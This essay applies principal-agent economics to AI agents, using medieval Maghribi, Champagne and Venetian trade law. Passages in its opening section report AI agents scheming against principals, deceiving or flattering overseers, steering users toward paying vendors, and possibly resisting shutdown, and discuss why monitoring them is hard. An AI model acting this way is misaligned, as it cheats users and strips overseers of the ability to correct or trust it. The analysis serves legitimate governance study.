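# How law can constrain AI agents that act beyond their principals' oversight

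## What goes wrong when an agent acts where its principal cannot watch?

An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. In a 1973 theoretical paper, the economist Stephen Ross described agency as one of the oldest codified forms of social life and found elements of it in nearly every contract. The principal-agent problem arises because the agent has their own interests and usually knows things about the work that the principal does not. Merchants and courts have dealt with this problem for centuries, through law and private reputation. AI agents now raise it again. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as using tools, sending messages or making payments, with little human direction.

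Long-distance trade is a simple example of the problem. In the eleventh century the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, did business across the Mediterranean. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, describe a merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) who has another trader sell his goods in Palermo, Sicily. The merchant is the principal and the trader is the agent. The buyer is a third party, meaning anyone outside the principal-agent relationship whom the agent deals with or harms. The arrangement saves the merchant a lot of money, but it also lets the agent report a lower price than the buyer paid and keep the difference. Ogilvie (2011) notes in *Principal-agent problems* that if such misconduct is too likely, principals will not employ agents at all, so honest agents lose work too.

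*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a modern counterpart, in which an AI agent makes purchases for its principal and the vendor is the third party. The principal sees the forty resulting orders but not the vendor's web page that the agent read beforehand, which may contain information a human buyer would have rejected. The principal also doesn't see the steps that led from the page to the order, unless somebody keeps a record of them.

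Economists sort these difficulties into two kinds, hidden action and hidden information. Arrow (1984) explains in *The Economics of Agency* that under hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does and sees only a result that also depends on luck. Because of that luck, the principal cannot work backwards from the result to the agent's conduct, so a low price in Palermo may mean a thieving agent or a bad market. Under hidden information, the principal may see the action but cannot judge it, because the agent knows something the principal does not. The merchant may know that his agent sold on a certain day without knowing whether the agent had good reason to wait until then.

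Hidden action is usually called moral hazard. The term comes from fire insurance, where a policy gives the owner less reason to take care and can even make arson profitable.

Principals can spend money on watching their agents, and agents can spend money on guarantees of good conduct, but some loss remains after both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this analysis, which comes from the economists Jensen and Meckling, to an AI agent's permissions: a principal who grants wider powers spends less time on review, but more can go wrong. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) makes the related point in *Governing AI Agents* that a principal cannot tighten control very far without losing the benefit of delegating.

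### Seeing, proving and punishing

A distant principal may be unable to see what his agent does, prove that the agent cheated, or punish him, and solving one of these problems does not solve the others. The merchant in Fustat cannot see the sale. If a traveller later tells him what the buyer really paid, he knows that his agent cheated, but he cannot yet prove it, because the traveller may have moved on and the agent can produce his own accounts. Even with perfect proof, the merchant may be unable to punish an agent who lives under another ruler or has spent the money. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for a person who cannot pay the damages a court would award.

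The company with the forty orders is in much the same position. It might learn what happened by reading a log, but still lack proof if the only log belongs to the firm that supplied the AI agent. Even if it has a reliable log, the firm may be in another country and have no assets in the company's own.

Third parties face these gaps too, often with less information, since they chose neither the agent nor its instructions. Sometimes the principal does not want to help them. In Kolt's example, an AI agent runs an online business profitably by ethically dubious means, which benefits the owner but harms the customers. Arrow applied the terms "principal" and "agent" broadly enough to cover such cases. He called the victim of a careless driver the principal and the driver the agent, because the victim sees the damage but not the lack of care. Lawyers use "principal" only for the person on whose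 behalf the agent acts.

### A condition for honesty

Whether a self-interested agent stays honest depends on what cheating brings in and what it costs. Edwards and Ogilvie describe two costs, a legal sanction and the loss of future business. Together they give a condition under which cheating does not pay:

**G ≤ pF + qδR/(1 − δ)**

G is the one-time gain from cheating. F is the legal sanction, and p is the chance that someone proves the breach and collects the sanction. R is the rent, the amount the agent earns per period in the relationship above its next best alternative, and q is the chance that cheating leads to permanent exclusion. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one coin due next period. An excluded agent loses R next period, which is worth δR today, then another R the period after, worth δ²R today, and so on forever. These losses total δR/(1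 − δ) in today's value.

The assumptions are strong. The agent knows all these numbers and cares only about expected money. The rent never changes, and the relationship has no known last period, when the agent would have no future business to lose. The sanction applies immediately, exclusion begins one period later, and the two penalties are added together. Neither penalty falls on an honest agent by mistake; if it did, honesty would protect the agent less. Real people also care about more than money. Arrow observed that professionals behave responsibly in good measure because of ethics they learn in training, which the economic models of his day left out.

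Suppose an agent gains G = 100 by cheating, earns a rent of R = 10 per period from continued business, has a discount factor of δ = 0.9, and is certain to be excluded if it cheats (q = 1). The lost rent is worth 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 90, which is less than 100, so an agent that fears only the loss of future business will cheat. A legal sanction of F = 200 makes up the difference of 10 once its probability p reaches 0.05, or one successful claim for every twenty breaches.

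So a weak court can matter a good deal where reputation alone is almost enough to deter cheating. Without any reputation (q = 0), the same sanction deters only if p reaches 0.5. If an agent owns no more than 50, he faces a sanction of 50 whatever the judge orders, and p must be 0.2 even though exclusion is certain. With a rent of 12, the lost business would be worth 108, and no court would be necessary. Edwards and Ogilvie, following the economist Avinash Dixit, stress that a group can punish effectively only if news of cheating travels quickly and accurately. If exclusion comes three periods later than in the example, the lost rent shrinks from 90 to about 66, and p must rise to about 0.17.

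Merchants had four legal mechanisms at their disposal besides reputation, and each works on particular terms of the condition.

| Mechanism | What it is | What it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Entry of an agent, its principal or its contract in a list that someone else keeps and others can consult | p, F and q, by showing whom to pursue or avoid |
| Third-party record | An account of what an agent did, which someone other than the agent and its principal keeps | p |
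| Witness | A person or system that observed an act or agreement and can later attest to it | p |
| Court | A public body that hears the claim and imposes a sanction | F |
| Reputation | Refusal by principals to deal with a known cheat | q |

Reputation is bilateral when only the cheated principal stops dealing with the agent, and multilateral when a whole group of principals does. Multilateral reputation also raises R, because an agent whom everybody shuns has a worse next best alternative. Registration deters agents only because it lets a claimant find the person to sue and a prospective principal find the person to avoid.

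Merchants could use both law and reputation. Ogilvie quotes a training manual for Armenian merchants from the 1680s, which advised the reader to ask several people about a man's reputation before trusting him with money, and even then to use a bill and witnesses and record every transaction several times. Historians disagree about how much law and reputation each contributed. Avner Greif assumes that the courts open to the Maghribi traders lacked the information and power to control distant agents, which amounts to a p close to zero. Edwards and Ogilvie object that those traders made considerable use of both Jewish and Muslim courts.

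### What changes when the agent is software

The trader in Palermo knew whose goods he was selling, but it can be hard to say who an AI agent's principal is. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists everyday tasks that people delegate, such as finding a shopper the best deals within a budget or drafting a policyholder's insurance claim. Each involves a developer, who made the AI model, a deployer, who put the AI agent to work, and a user, such as the shopper, who gives it a task. The legal scholar Anat Lior, whose work *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews, would identify the principal by involvement, supervisory power and direct control over the AI agent's actions. By that test, the developer and deployer can both be principals, with joint liability. Whether the AI agent's act legally binds any of them is a separate question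 that depends on the doctrine of authority.

When an AI agent has more than one principal, their interests can conflict. Kolt asks whether the companies that pay to develop and run AI agents may expect the agents to serve the companies' commercial interests to some extent. A shopping agent that steers its user towards vendors who pay the deployer would cheat the user to benefit the deployer, and the deployer would be unlikely to report it.

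AI agents also delegate to other AI agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes a supervising AI agent that assigns subtasks and combines the answers into one decision, so hidden action and hidden information also arise between AI agents. Kolt notes that the human at the top of the chain may know even less about a subagent than the AI agent that appointed it does.

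An operator can also run many copies of one AI agent at once. If each copy overcharges a customer by one euro, a hundred thousand such transactions bring the deployer 100,000 euros, while no customer has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. G is then large and p is tiny. Exclusion may not hurt the operator much either if it can start a fresh copy under a new name.

The hardest question is whose gains and losses the condition describes. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies AI agents whose price depends on the computation they use. The customer sees the final output but not the reasoning or choices behind it, and this form of billing creates a severe moral hazard. The paper calls the AI agent "the Agent", but the money goes to the business that sells the service. That business keeps the saving if it skimps on hidden effort, and it pays the damages if a court awards them. The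 software has no obvious stake in either. However, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* cites recent evidence of scheming, in which AI agents covertly pursue goals that conflict with their principals', and attributes such conflicts to training. An AI agent may therefore act against its principal even when no person hoped to profit, and a fine would not obviously change the agent's behaviour.

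### Why the usual remedies may fail

Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the three ordinary ways to control an agent, might each prove ineffective against AI agents.

Incentives such as profit-sharing work through self-interest, which AI agents do not have by default. A developer might build it in, but an AI agent that valued money of its own would then have an unnecessary conflict of interest with its principal. Kolt adds that the problem is often competence. A customer-service AI agent that misstates company policy when asked an unfamiliar question has no bad motive, and a bonus would not help. This is a fair objection to paying or fining software, but it is weaker when applied to the deployer, for whom G can stand for the money saved by testing and supervising too little.

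AI agents are hard for people to monitor because they act much faster than people do and at a large scale. Some tasks, such as business decisions for an online shop, are hard to judge even afterwards, and AI agents may take steps that nobody expected. Kolt also borrows an argument from Crootof, Kaminski and Price that it is circular to ask people to check systems meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they have the same weaknesses, and their failures could spread widely once people rely on them. Gabison and Xian add that an AI agent's own outputs can mislead its overseer through flattery or outright deception.

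Yet an AI agent is in some ways easier to watch than a trader in Palermo was. Kolt acknowledges that designers can make it log its activities automatically, that developers can read the intermediate reasoning steps it produces, and that researchers can run experiments on it that they could not run on a human. Good logs would raise p considerably. But the developer or deployer usually holds the logs at first, and may be the party a claimant wants to sue.

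An agent that misbehaves can face dismissal, legal penalties or informal sanctions such as disgrace. Dismissing an AI agent means switching it off, which may be expensive where important work depends on it. Kolt also considers the possibility that a capable AI agent would resist. Fines and prison do not deter something that values neither money nor freedom, and disgrace does not deter something indifferent to its reputation. Teaching AI agents to value their freedom would give them a reason to resist shutdown.

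Eliza Mik, who reviewed an earlier version of Kolt's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, doubts that AI agents should be described as actors at all. She insists that they are software, and that what looks like disloyalty may be bad programming or a sloppy prompt. She sees the question as the old problem of "many hands", or how to divide liability among everyone who developed, deployed and used the program.

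Her objection and Kolt's argument are more compatible than they first appear. Kolt's reasons count mainly against penalties that target the software. Developers and deployers have money and customers to lose, and Kolt cites work by Jacob and Shapira which suggests that producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational sanctions, so F and R can be large for them. But p remains doubtful, because a claimant still has to show what the AI agent did and which of the people behind it should answer for the harm.

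## How did medieval merchants use reputation to control distant agents?

An eleventh-century merchant who stayed at home needed agents to do almost everything with his goods abroad. They loaded and unloaded ships, paid customs duties and bribes, stored the merchandise, and decided when, to whom and at what price to sell it. Almost everything historians know about how the Maghribi traders managed such agents comes from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom in Fustat for discarded writings that might contain the name of God. It also held many secular papers, including business letters, accounts and contracts. Social scientists call these merchants "Maghribi traders", while *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg, 2011) calls them Geniza businessmen.

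The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents that concern known traders. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) counts 55 accounts and 26 court documents among them, and most of the rest are letters between merchants and agents. The collection is patchy because nobody deposited papers systematically and no trader's complete correspondence survives.

In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), Greif argued that a "coalition" of traders kept agents honest. Under his 1989 definition, which Edwards and Ogilvie quote, each merchant in the coalition employs only agents who are members, and no merchant employs an agent who has cheated another member. If a known cheat sends out his own goods, agents may cheat him without harming their reputations.

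The last rule mattered because most of these traders were both merchants and agents. Greif found that 71 per cent of those who appear repeatedly acted in both roles. A trader who cheated therefore risked his own goods and any money others owed him. About three quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which two traders handled each other's business without pay. The reward for honesty was mostly continued help from other traders, though Greif's model represents it as a wage.

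### Why collective refusal is cheaper

In the model, a merchant hires an agent and pays him a wage W each period. An agent without work earns w elsewhere. An agent who holds the merchant's goods can cheat and take α instead of his wage, and the merchant then dismisses him. At the start of each later period, another merchant hires the known cheat with probability h. If nobody does, he earns w and tries again the next period. The discount factor is β, written as δ in the earlier condition for honesty.

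Suppose for now that honest agents never lose their jobs. An honest agent then earns W in every period. His alternative is a career of cheating, which brings α in the first period. In each later period it brings α with probability h, when somebody hires him and he cheats again, and w otherwise. Honesty pays at least as well if

**W ≥ α − β(1 − h)(α − w)**

In a numerical example, an agent can steal α = 10, could earn w = 1 per period outside the trade, and values next period's income at β = 0.9 of today's. If no merchant ever rehires a cheat (h = 0), the lowest wage that keeps the agent honest is 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. An honest career at this wage is worth 1.9/0.1 = 19 today, the same as stealing 10 now and earning an outside income worth 9 from the next period on. If merchants rehire a cheat with probability 0.5 each period, the wage must be at least 5.95. If a merchant always rehires him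 at once, it must be at least 10, the whole amount he could steal.

Collective refusal lets a merchant pay his agent less, because the prospect of losing work with other merchants also deters cheating. An agent paid 1.9 earns only 0.9 more than he could elsewhere, but he loses that 0.9 in every future period if he cheats. If half the merchants would still hire him, dismissal is a milder punishment, so each merchant must pay more to keep him honest. The difference can decide whether trade happens at all. If an agent adds 5 per period to what a merchant could earn without one, the merchant will hire at 1.9 but not at the 5.95 he would have to pay when only half the merchants refuse cheats.

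Even a merchant who had lost nothing to a cheat had a reason not to hire him, however capable he was. Greif's explanation depends on the possibility that a merchant and his agent part through nobody's fault, for instance because a trade route shifts or the merchant goes bankrupt. Only an honest agent can find another place afterwards, so a job is worth less to a known cheat, who therefore needs a higher wage to stay honest. Suppose that such separations happen with probability 0.1 per period and that an honest agent out of work finds a new merchant with probability 0.5. By the equations in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord 2006), an honest agent then needs a wage of about 1.97 and a cheat 2.71. Each merchant saves money by hiring someone other than the cheat, so nobody has to organise a boycott.

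The argument is circular but not fallacious. An agent who has cheated is expensive to hire only because merchants expect one another to refuse him. If they expected one another to forgive him, he would command the same wage as an honest agent, and they would have no reason to refuse him. Greif argues that the traders' shared culture led them to expect refusal. He points to Muslim and Jewish ideas of collective responsibility, and to social ties among immigrants that spread news of who had cheated.

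Harbord found that the difference in wages explains why merchants don't hire an agent who cheated someone else, but not why the victim dismisses him. If merchants can see only what their own agents do, the victim gains nothing by replacing the cheat with a new agent, so he will keep the cheat if finding a replacement costs anything. Agents foresee this, so they cheat, and cooperation collapses.

Harbord's solution draws on a practice Greif had reported, in which traders shunned a cheat until he compensated his victim and then resumed business with him. The compensation must at least equal what the agent gained by cheating, but he will pay it only if it is less than he would lose from permanent exclusion. Mistakes also do less harm under this arrangement, because a wrongly accused agent can settle the claim and keep working. However, the prospect of compensation gives merchants a motive to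 accuse honest agents. Harbord suggests that the rule that let agents cheat an accused merchant may have discouraged false claims.

### What the news network had to do

The probability h depends largely on news. A merchant who hasn't heard about a fraud may hire the cheat in good faith. In the simple example, every increase of 0.1 in h adds 0.81 to the wage that all merchants must pay. If one merchant in five hired the cheat out of ignorance, making h = 0.2, the wage would rise from 1.9 to 3.52.

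Greif points out that merchants need to be able to find out about an agent before hiring him, but they don't all need to know of every fraud. The letters suggest that traders put real effort into this. Greif cites a count by Goldberg in which about 15 per cent of the letters' content concerns the behaviour of other traders, more than any other subject except reports of transactions. Agents also tried to create favourable news about themselves by naming witnesses who could confirm their reports, and sometimes by absorbing a loss.

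One letter describes an agent in Palermo, Khalluf ben Musa, who sold another trader's pepper at a low price because he feared that waiting would look suspicious. He later sold his own pepper for more and shared the gain with the other trader, although no law required it. Greif thinks Khalluf did this to build his reputation with the whole group, since he planned to do less business with that trader in future. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end an unsatisfactory partnership without trouble, and the letter is compatible with either explanation.

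Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, studied more than 200 of the merchants' letters and asked what pattern of contacts could have carried the news. She describes a "small-world network", in which a few ties link clusters of closely connected traders. A merchant in Fustat could then learn about an agent in Palermo through one well-placed contact, even if he knew no one else there. Bernstein concludes that such a network might have supported trade with little or no help from public courts. This makes Greif's account more plausible but doesn't prove that the traders managed without courts.

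### Did the traders really punish cheats together?

Besides pointing to the traders' use of courts, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work.

The best-known example is Abun ben Sadaqa, a Maghribi trader in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abun wrote to Hayyim, a former associate, complaining that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters. In another letter he wrote that nobody in the region would do business with him. Greif interprets this as the punishment his theory predicts, because people Abun had not harmed stopped dealing with him.

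Edwards and Ogilvie interpret the affair as mainly legal. As Greif summarises their case, they argue that the accusation came up in court, that Abun was accused of robbing the government, and that the "elder" need not have been a trader. They treat the damage to Abun's reputation as a supplement to formal sanctions.

Greif uses the original text to answer each point. The word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. A court might sit in a *majlis*, but Greif finds no other sign that one did here. Abun worried about what would happen if the authorities heard the rumours, which implies that they had not. Gil identified the money as the estate of a Maghribi trader from Sicily who had died in Jerusalem.

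Greif makes the stronger case in this exchange, though not on every detail. He originally wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abun. His critics object that Abun's correspondent was in Alexandria, about 315 miles from Jerusalem. Greif replies that Hayyim must have told his relatives in Sicily, which is likely enough but still a guess.

Goldberg notes that Abun cleared his name but still had little success in keeping his associates or finding new ones. So exclusion was a real punishment, but traders could also impose it on a man they had no good reason to punish.

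A dispute from about 1040 shows how reputation and law could work together. Ya'qub ibn 'Allan, a merchant in Fustat, accused his agent in Tunisia, Yahya ben Musa, of failing to send him the proceeds of a sale. After several unsuccessful appeals to the Jewish court, he threatened to publicise Yahya's conduct among Jewish communities in east and west, and above all in Jerusalem, where many communities had representatives. In Tunisia, people who owed Yahya money began to withhold it.

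Edwards and Ogilvie argue that a power of attorney in an unrelated matter caused the hostility, that the unpaid debts belonged to the estate of Yahya's father, and that the case shows a working legal system. Greif thinks they missed the connection because one document refers to Ya'qub by an honorific name, and he notes that Yahya had inherited his father's obligations. In Greif's reading, the accusation spread through the court papers and the other traders punished Yahya. Yahya wrote that he would obey a judgment because he wanted to be cleared, so even a court that could not make him pay could help restore his good name.

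Greif accepts that courts publicized misconduct, registered agreements, confirmed that people had kept them, and dealt with debts that were easy to verify. But he claims that fear of the court was not what kept distant agents honest.

### How much did the courts matter?

The traders usually went to a Jewish court first, as Edwards and Ogilvie note, and sometimes recorded the same transaction before a Muslim judge as well. According to the Geniza historian Goitein, Jewish officials could hand a defaulting debtor over to the Muslim authorities. Gil describes cases in which those authorities sent soldiers to make a debtor pay.

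Greif's first reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), objected that most of the court cases cited against him came from the settlement of dead traders' estates. The law required a legal procedure for settling estates, so these cases are little evidence of how merchants dealt with living agents.

Greif's later count supports this objection. He finds at most four agency disputes among Maghribi traders in all the sources that his critics cite. In Gil's main collection of 745 documents, he counts 29 court documents. (This is hard to reconcile with his figure of 26 for the larger set of 818, but both numbers are small.) Only 12 of the 29 concern trade. Six are contracts, three arise from agency disputes, and three are deeds that may be connected with such disputes. Even if all three deeds are included, agency disputes account for only six of the 745 documents,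 or 0.8 per cent.

Edwards and Ogilvie respond that the Geniza is a biased sample. The custom of depositing papers applied to Hebrew script, which might contain the name of God, but Muslim courts wrote their records in Arabic script. A merchant could therefore have sued his agent before a Muslim judge without any record reaching the synagogue. They conclude that we cannot tell from the surviving documents how important the law was. Greif complains that in 2008 they said the evidence showed widespread use of the courts, and that they raised selection bias only after he disputed that evidence. His criticism of how their argument developed is fair, but the sampling problem remains.

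Greif has better answers to the concern that records of lawsuits against agents may not have survived. Many papers in Arabic script did survive, because people cleared out old documents without sorting them. Jews took most civil cases to Jewish courts, and legal papers form the largest group of historical documents in the Geniza. The letters are also full of business and personal news, so they ought to mention lawsuits against agents. Nahray ben Nissim, the most prominent Maghribi trader of the later eleventh century, used both Jewish and Muslim courts in cases about estates, but no document shows him in court over an agency dispute.

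Another comparison, between long-distance trade and other business, is harder to explain by missing Arabic records. The historian Phillip Ackerman-Lieberman published 105 legal documents about partnerships. About 35 concern long-distance trade, and at most three of those reveal a trade dispute. The other 70 concern commercial and industrial partnerships, and 22 of those reveal one. Missing records could explain this difference only if disputes over distant trade were far more likely to be missing than other business disputes.

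Still, as Greif notes, the number of lawsuits cannot show how well the law deterred cheating, because lawsuits are rare both when every agent fears the court and when the court is powerless. The same problem affects his own theory, since merchants rarely have to carry out a threat that works.

The Jewish court had no means of its own to force a defendant to stand trial or to check an agent's report from abroad. It awarded neither damages nor interest on late payments, and difficult cases could last for years. In 1085 Yahuda ben Musa, a trader in Alexandria, sued a former partner in Fustat after hearing that the man was there. The partner had avoided him and had sent neither money nor accounts since their partnership began around 1075. In the condition for honesty, both the chance of a successful claim and the sanction were therefore low.

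The merchants' choice of contract also suggests that they relied on reputation. Jewish law treated an unpaid agent as a messenger and seldom made him liable for a loss. The traders could have gained more legal protection by paying their agents, as the Genoese did, but they mostly preferred formal friendship. Edwards and Ogilvie reasonably reply, again citing Goitein, that friends who helped each other informally usually had one or more legal partnerships as well, so an agent who seemed to depend only on goodwill may have had a contract with the same merchant.

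Greif's claim that the group was closed has weaker support. Edwards and Ogilvie name non-Maghribi partners and agents, and treat them as evidence against an exclusive coalition. Greif finds six to ten Muslims in their references, compared with at least 550 Maghribi associates in the documents the examples come from. He says his theory allows for some outsiders but predicts that they will be few, because an outsider has no future business within the group to lose. The numbers fit that prediction, but in his 1989 definition merchants employed only members, so the stricter claim his critics dispute came from him.

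In their published article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some Maghribi traders had a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts. They deny that this web was exclusive or had a clear membership, and that it made the Maghribis very different from European merchants. Greif, however, believes that the Genoese relied much more on courts than the Maghribis did.

Goldberg takes a position between the two sides, arguing that the business community did collectively use reputation to enforce agreements, but rather differently from how Greif proposed. In an earlier dissertation, which Greif quotes, she found that merchants relied on their community rather than the legal system for much of the enforcement in agency matters. The publisher's description of Goldberg (2012), her book on the Geniza merchants, mentions both personal gossip and legal mechanisms.

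A view like this fits the evidence best. The letters show traders punishing people who had not cheated them personally, which bilateral reputation cannot explain, but they do not show a closed club with an agreed rule of expulsion. Courts seem to have been poor at making distant agents pay but useful for establishing facts that other traders cared about.

### A judge who keeps records for strangers

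Gossip works less well when traders meet once and have no friends in common. This was often the case at the Champagne fairs, a cycle of markets in what is now north-eastern France that drew merchants from much of western Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, proposed that a private judge could make reputation work there. Their judge keeps a record of unpaid judgments but cannot seize goods or imprison anyone.

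Before two merchants trade, each pays the judge a small fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment. If neither has one, they trade. A merchant who is cheated can then pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made this enquiry before trading. If the complaint is justified, the judge awards damages. The loser may refuse to pay, but the judge will report this to anyone who asks, and later partners will not deal with him honestly.

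Checking a stranger costs money, and each merchant would like others to do the checking that keeps everyone honest. The rule about enquiries solves this problem, which ordinary gossip leaves unsolved, by giving each merchant a selfish reason to consult the record every time. If he doesn't, he loses his right to complain, and his partner can cheat him safely.

Suppose an honest deal earns a merchant 1 per period, the enquiry costs 0.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. His future trade is then worth 0.8 × 0.9/0.1 = 7.2 today. He will pay a judgment of less than 7.2, because refusing would forfeit that trade. If cheating earns him 2 more than honest trade, any judgment between 2 and 7.2 deters him. The award must also cover the victim's expenses in bringing the complaint, or nobody will complain. Under these conditions, two strangers can trust each other even if they don't expect to meet again.

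This arrangement needs far less information than the Maghribi network. A merchant can ask one person one question instead of following the affairs of hundreds of others. Seller ratings in online marketplaces serve a similar purpose. But everyone now depends on the record keeper. A dishonest judge could demand a bribe from an honest merchant by threatening to report a judgment that doesn't exist. Milgrom, North and Weingast show that the judge can have reason to stay honest if extortion would lose him enough future fees. This requires merchants to find out about the extortion, so the judge's honesty depends on reputation too.

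Edwards and Ogilvie raise a historical objection in a separate 2012 article, *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* They argue that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne, and later the French crown, appointed wardens who judged disputes there, and other public courts also heard merchants' cases. These officials had coercive powers that the judge in the model lacks. Edwards and Ogilvie also attribute the fairs' success and later decline largely to these rulers' policies.

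If they are right, the fairs are a poor example of trade without the state. The model's logic still holds, since a record of unpaid judgments can deter cheating whoever keeps it. But a public court can also enforce a judgment by seizing the goods of a merchant who does not intend to return and so has no reason to fear exclusion from future fairs.

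## How did Venice and Genoa use registration, witnesses and courts?

The courts of medieval Venice had trouble both finding out what a distant agent had done and making him pay. Venetian merchants traded in Constantinople, the Crusader States and Alexandria, largely with money raised from Venetians who stayed at home. They needed these investors because a round trip to the East took six to nine months and the sailing seasons overlapped, so a merchant couldn't fund one voyage from the profits of the last. González de Lara (2008), in *The secret of Venetian success*, finds nobles, craftsmen, priests, nuns and notaries among the investors. In 1226 a woman named Soria put just over 8 pounds into a voyage by a merchant who was apparently not related to her. When Raniero Zeno, the doge (Venice's head of state), died in 1268, he had about half his fortune in 132 separate ventures.

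The investor was the principal, and the merchant who sailed with the money was the agent. The merchant could cheat by settling in another city with everything he carried, or by coming home and understating his earnings. The contract determined how much he could gain by understating them.

### Two contracts for one voyage

Under a sea loan, the agent owed a fixed sum, regardless of profit, if the goods arrived safely. The investor bore the loss if the ship sank, or if pirates or a foreign ruler took the cargo. Medieval Sourcebook's *A Promissory Note Secured By Collateral, 1200* translates one such contract. Two men received 1,600 gold coins in Messina, Sicily, "at the risk of God and the sea", and promised to repay 55 solidi in Provence for each ounce of gold.

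Under a commenda, the agent owed the investor a share of the voyage's profit, which in Venice was three quarters. The agent kept the remaining quarter for his labour. The investor bore any losses on his capital, whether from trading or at sea.

Suppose an investor hands over 100 pounds, and that the sea loan fixes the repayment at 130. (Venetian sea loans could pay up to 40 per cent interest.)

| What the goods bring in | Sea loan: investor gets | Sea loan: agent gets | Commenda: investor gets | Commenda: agent gets |
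|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180, after a good sale | 130 | 50 | 160 | 20 |
| 90, after a bad sale | 130 | −40 | 90 | 0 |
| 0, after a shipwreck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a bad sale, an agent with a sea loan has to pay 40 pounds of his own money, which might ruin a poor man. The commenda shifts that risk to the investor, who can spread it over many voyages as Zeno did. In her doctoral thesis, *Enforceability and risk-sharing in financial contracts* (2000), González de Lara treats both contracts as the best people could do given what courts could enforce and verify.

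An agent can profit from many more lies under a commenda than under a sea loan. After a good sale, an agent with a sea loan owes 130 pounds whatever price he reports, so he can gain only by falsely claiming that disaster struck. Under the commenda, if he reports 120 pounds instead of 180, the investor receives 115 instead of 160 and the agent keeps 65 instead of 20. He gains 45 pounds, three quarters of the profit he hid.

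A disaster at sea was fairly easy to check because many people saw it. In 1219 the captain of the ship *Lo Carello* and several merchants on board testified that it had sunk near Negroponte, in Greece, and that Domenico Gradenigo had lost goods worth 110 hyperpers, a Byzantine gold coin. Venetian contracts excused an agent only if the loss was "clearly apparent". They either named the ship's master and the ports of call or required the agent to sail in a state convoy, so an investor knew whom to ask.

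To check the profit on a commenda, a court had to know what the agent had paid for the goods, what he had sold them for, and what he had spent on freight, storage, customs and bribes. It also had to know whether the sea had damaged any of the goods or the crew had stolen any.

### How the city learned what an agent had done

Between the 1180s and the 1220s, Venice built up the means to answer these questions. González de Lara describes officials who dealt with an agent at each stage of his voyage.

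The Maritime Statutes of 1229 required every ship above 200 tons to carry a scribe, who registered the number, weight and owner of all goods loaded or unloaded. He also recorded the contracts of the merchants on board and had to report any fraud. The captain was responsible for the registered goods unless the sea, a fire or an enemy destroyed them. An agent who blamed a missing bale on theft was therefore making a claim against the captain, who had good reason to contradict him.

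From the early thirteenth century the state also organised convoys to its colonies and back, and its officials supervised the merchants throughout. Freight rates on these voyages were public, and customs officers in Venice or the commander of the fleet collected the charges. This made it hard for an agent to exaggerate what he had paid for transport.

Abroad, the agent dealt with Venetian governors and consuls. Venice had permanent judges in Constantinople from 1186. It installed governors in Constantinople (1205), Coron and Modon (1208), Negroponte (1216) and Crete (1219). It also had a consul in Alexandria from 1208. These officials oversaw customs duties and ran warehouses and lodgings. They also recorded the prices Venetians paid for cotton and pepper when Venice bought those goods as a single buyer in Acre or Alexandria.

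In Venice, merchants had to use official brokers from 1225. The brokers collected taxes on trade and policed the market, so they could also know what an agent's goods had sold for.

An agent who claimed to have brought home ten bales of pepper would thus have had to account for the other two if the scribe had registered twelve. But the price records that González de Lara cites cover only two goods, and officials are unlikely to have kept accounts of bribes. Other merchants on the voyage could fill some of these gaps as witnesses.

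### What the courts did with the information

Changes in Venetian law suggest that the courts became better at checking profits. The earliest statutes, from about 1195, required an agent to give the investor an account by an agreed date and accepted his oath as proof that it was true, although they already demanded witnesses for a loss at sea. The statutes of 1229 required a detailed account of every transaction in order. A revision of 1233 made the court responsible for verifying the account in a lawsuit. Under the statutes of 1242, an investor had to produce reliable witnesses, and the agent had to pay whatever the investor could prove he owed.

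An agent who lost his case had eight days to pay or reach a settlement. If he did neither, he had to stay within the court's territory for a month and then spend a month in prison, after which the court seized his goods. In 1241 a court auctioned a dead merchant's belongings and, when these did not cover his debts, sold his house as well. Relatives also used the courts, as when Andrea Donato sued his son-in-law over a failed commenda in 1224 and obtained a house.

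The courts could enforce a contract long after the voyage. In 1170 the brothers Marco and Pietro Giustiniani financed Vitale Bembo's trip to Constantinople. The Byzantine emperor then seized Bembo's goods, and because the financing was a sea loan, Bembo owed the brothers nothing. Twenty years later another emperor sent compensation, and the doge and his court ordered that the brothers be paid in full before Bembo got anything.

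None of the lawsuits González de Lara describes is clearly about an agent who falsified his profits. Her evidence that courts could detect this kind of fraud comes mainly from statutes and contract terms. Sea loans and commenda contracts both set the penalty for late payment at double the amount due, plus 20 per cent interest a year. If a court applied this to the 45 pounds in the example, the agent would owe 90 pounds plus interest. Leaving aside the interest and the threat of prison, this penalty would deter an agent with no future business to lose only if investors could prove at least half of such frauds. A smaller share would be enough to deter an agent who had future business to lose.

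### Why an agent with the money came home

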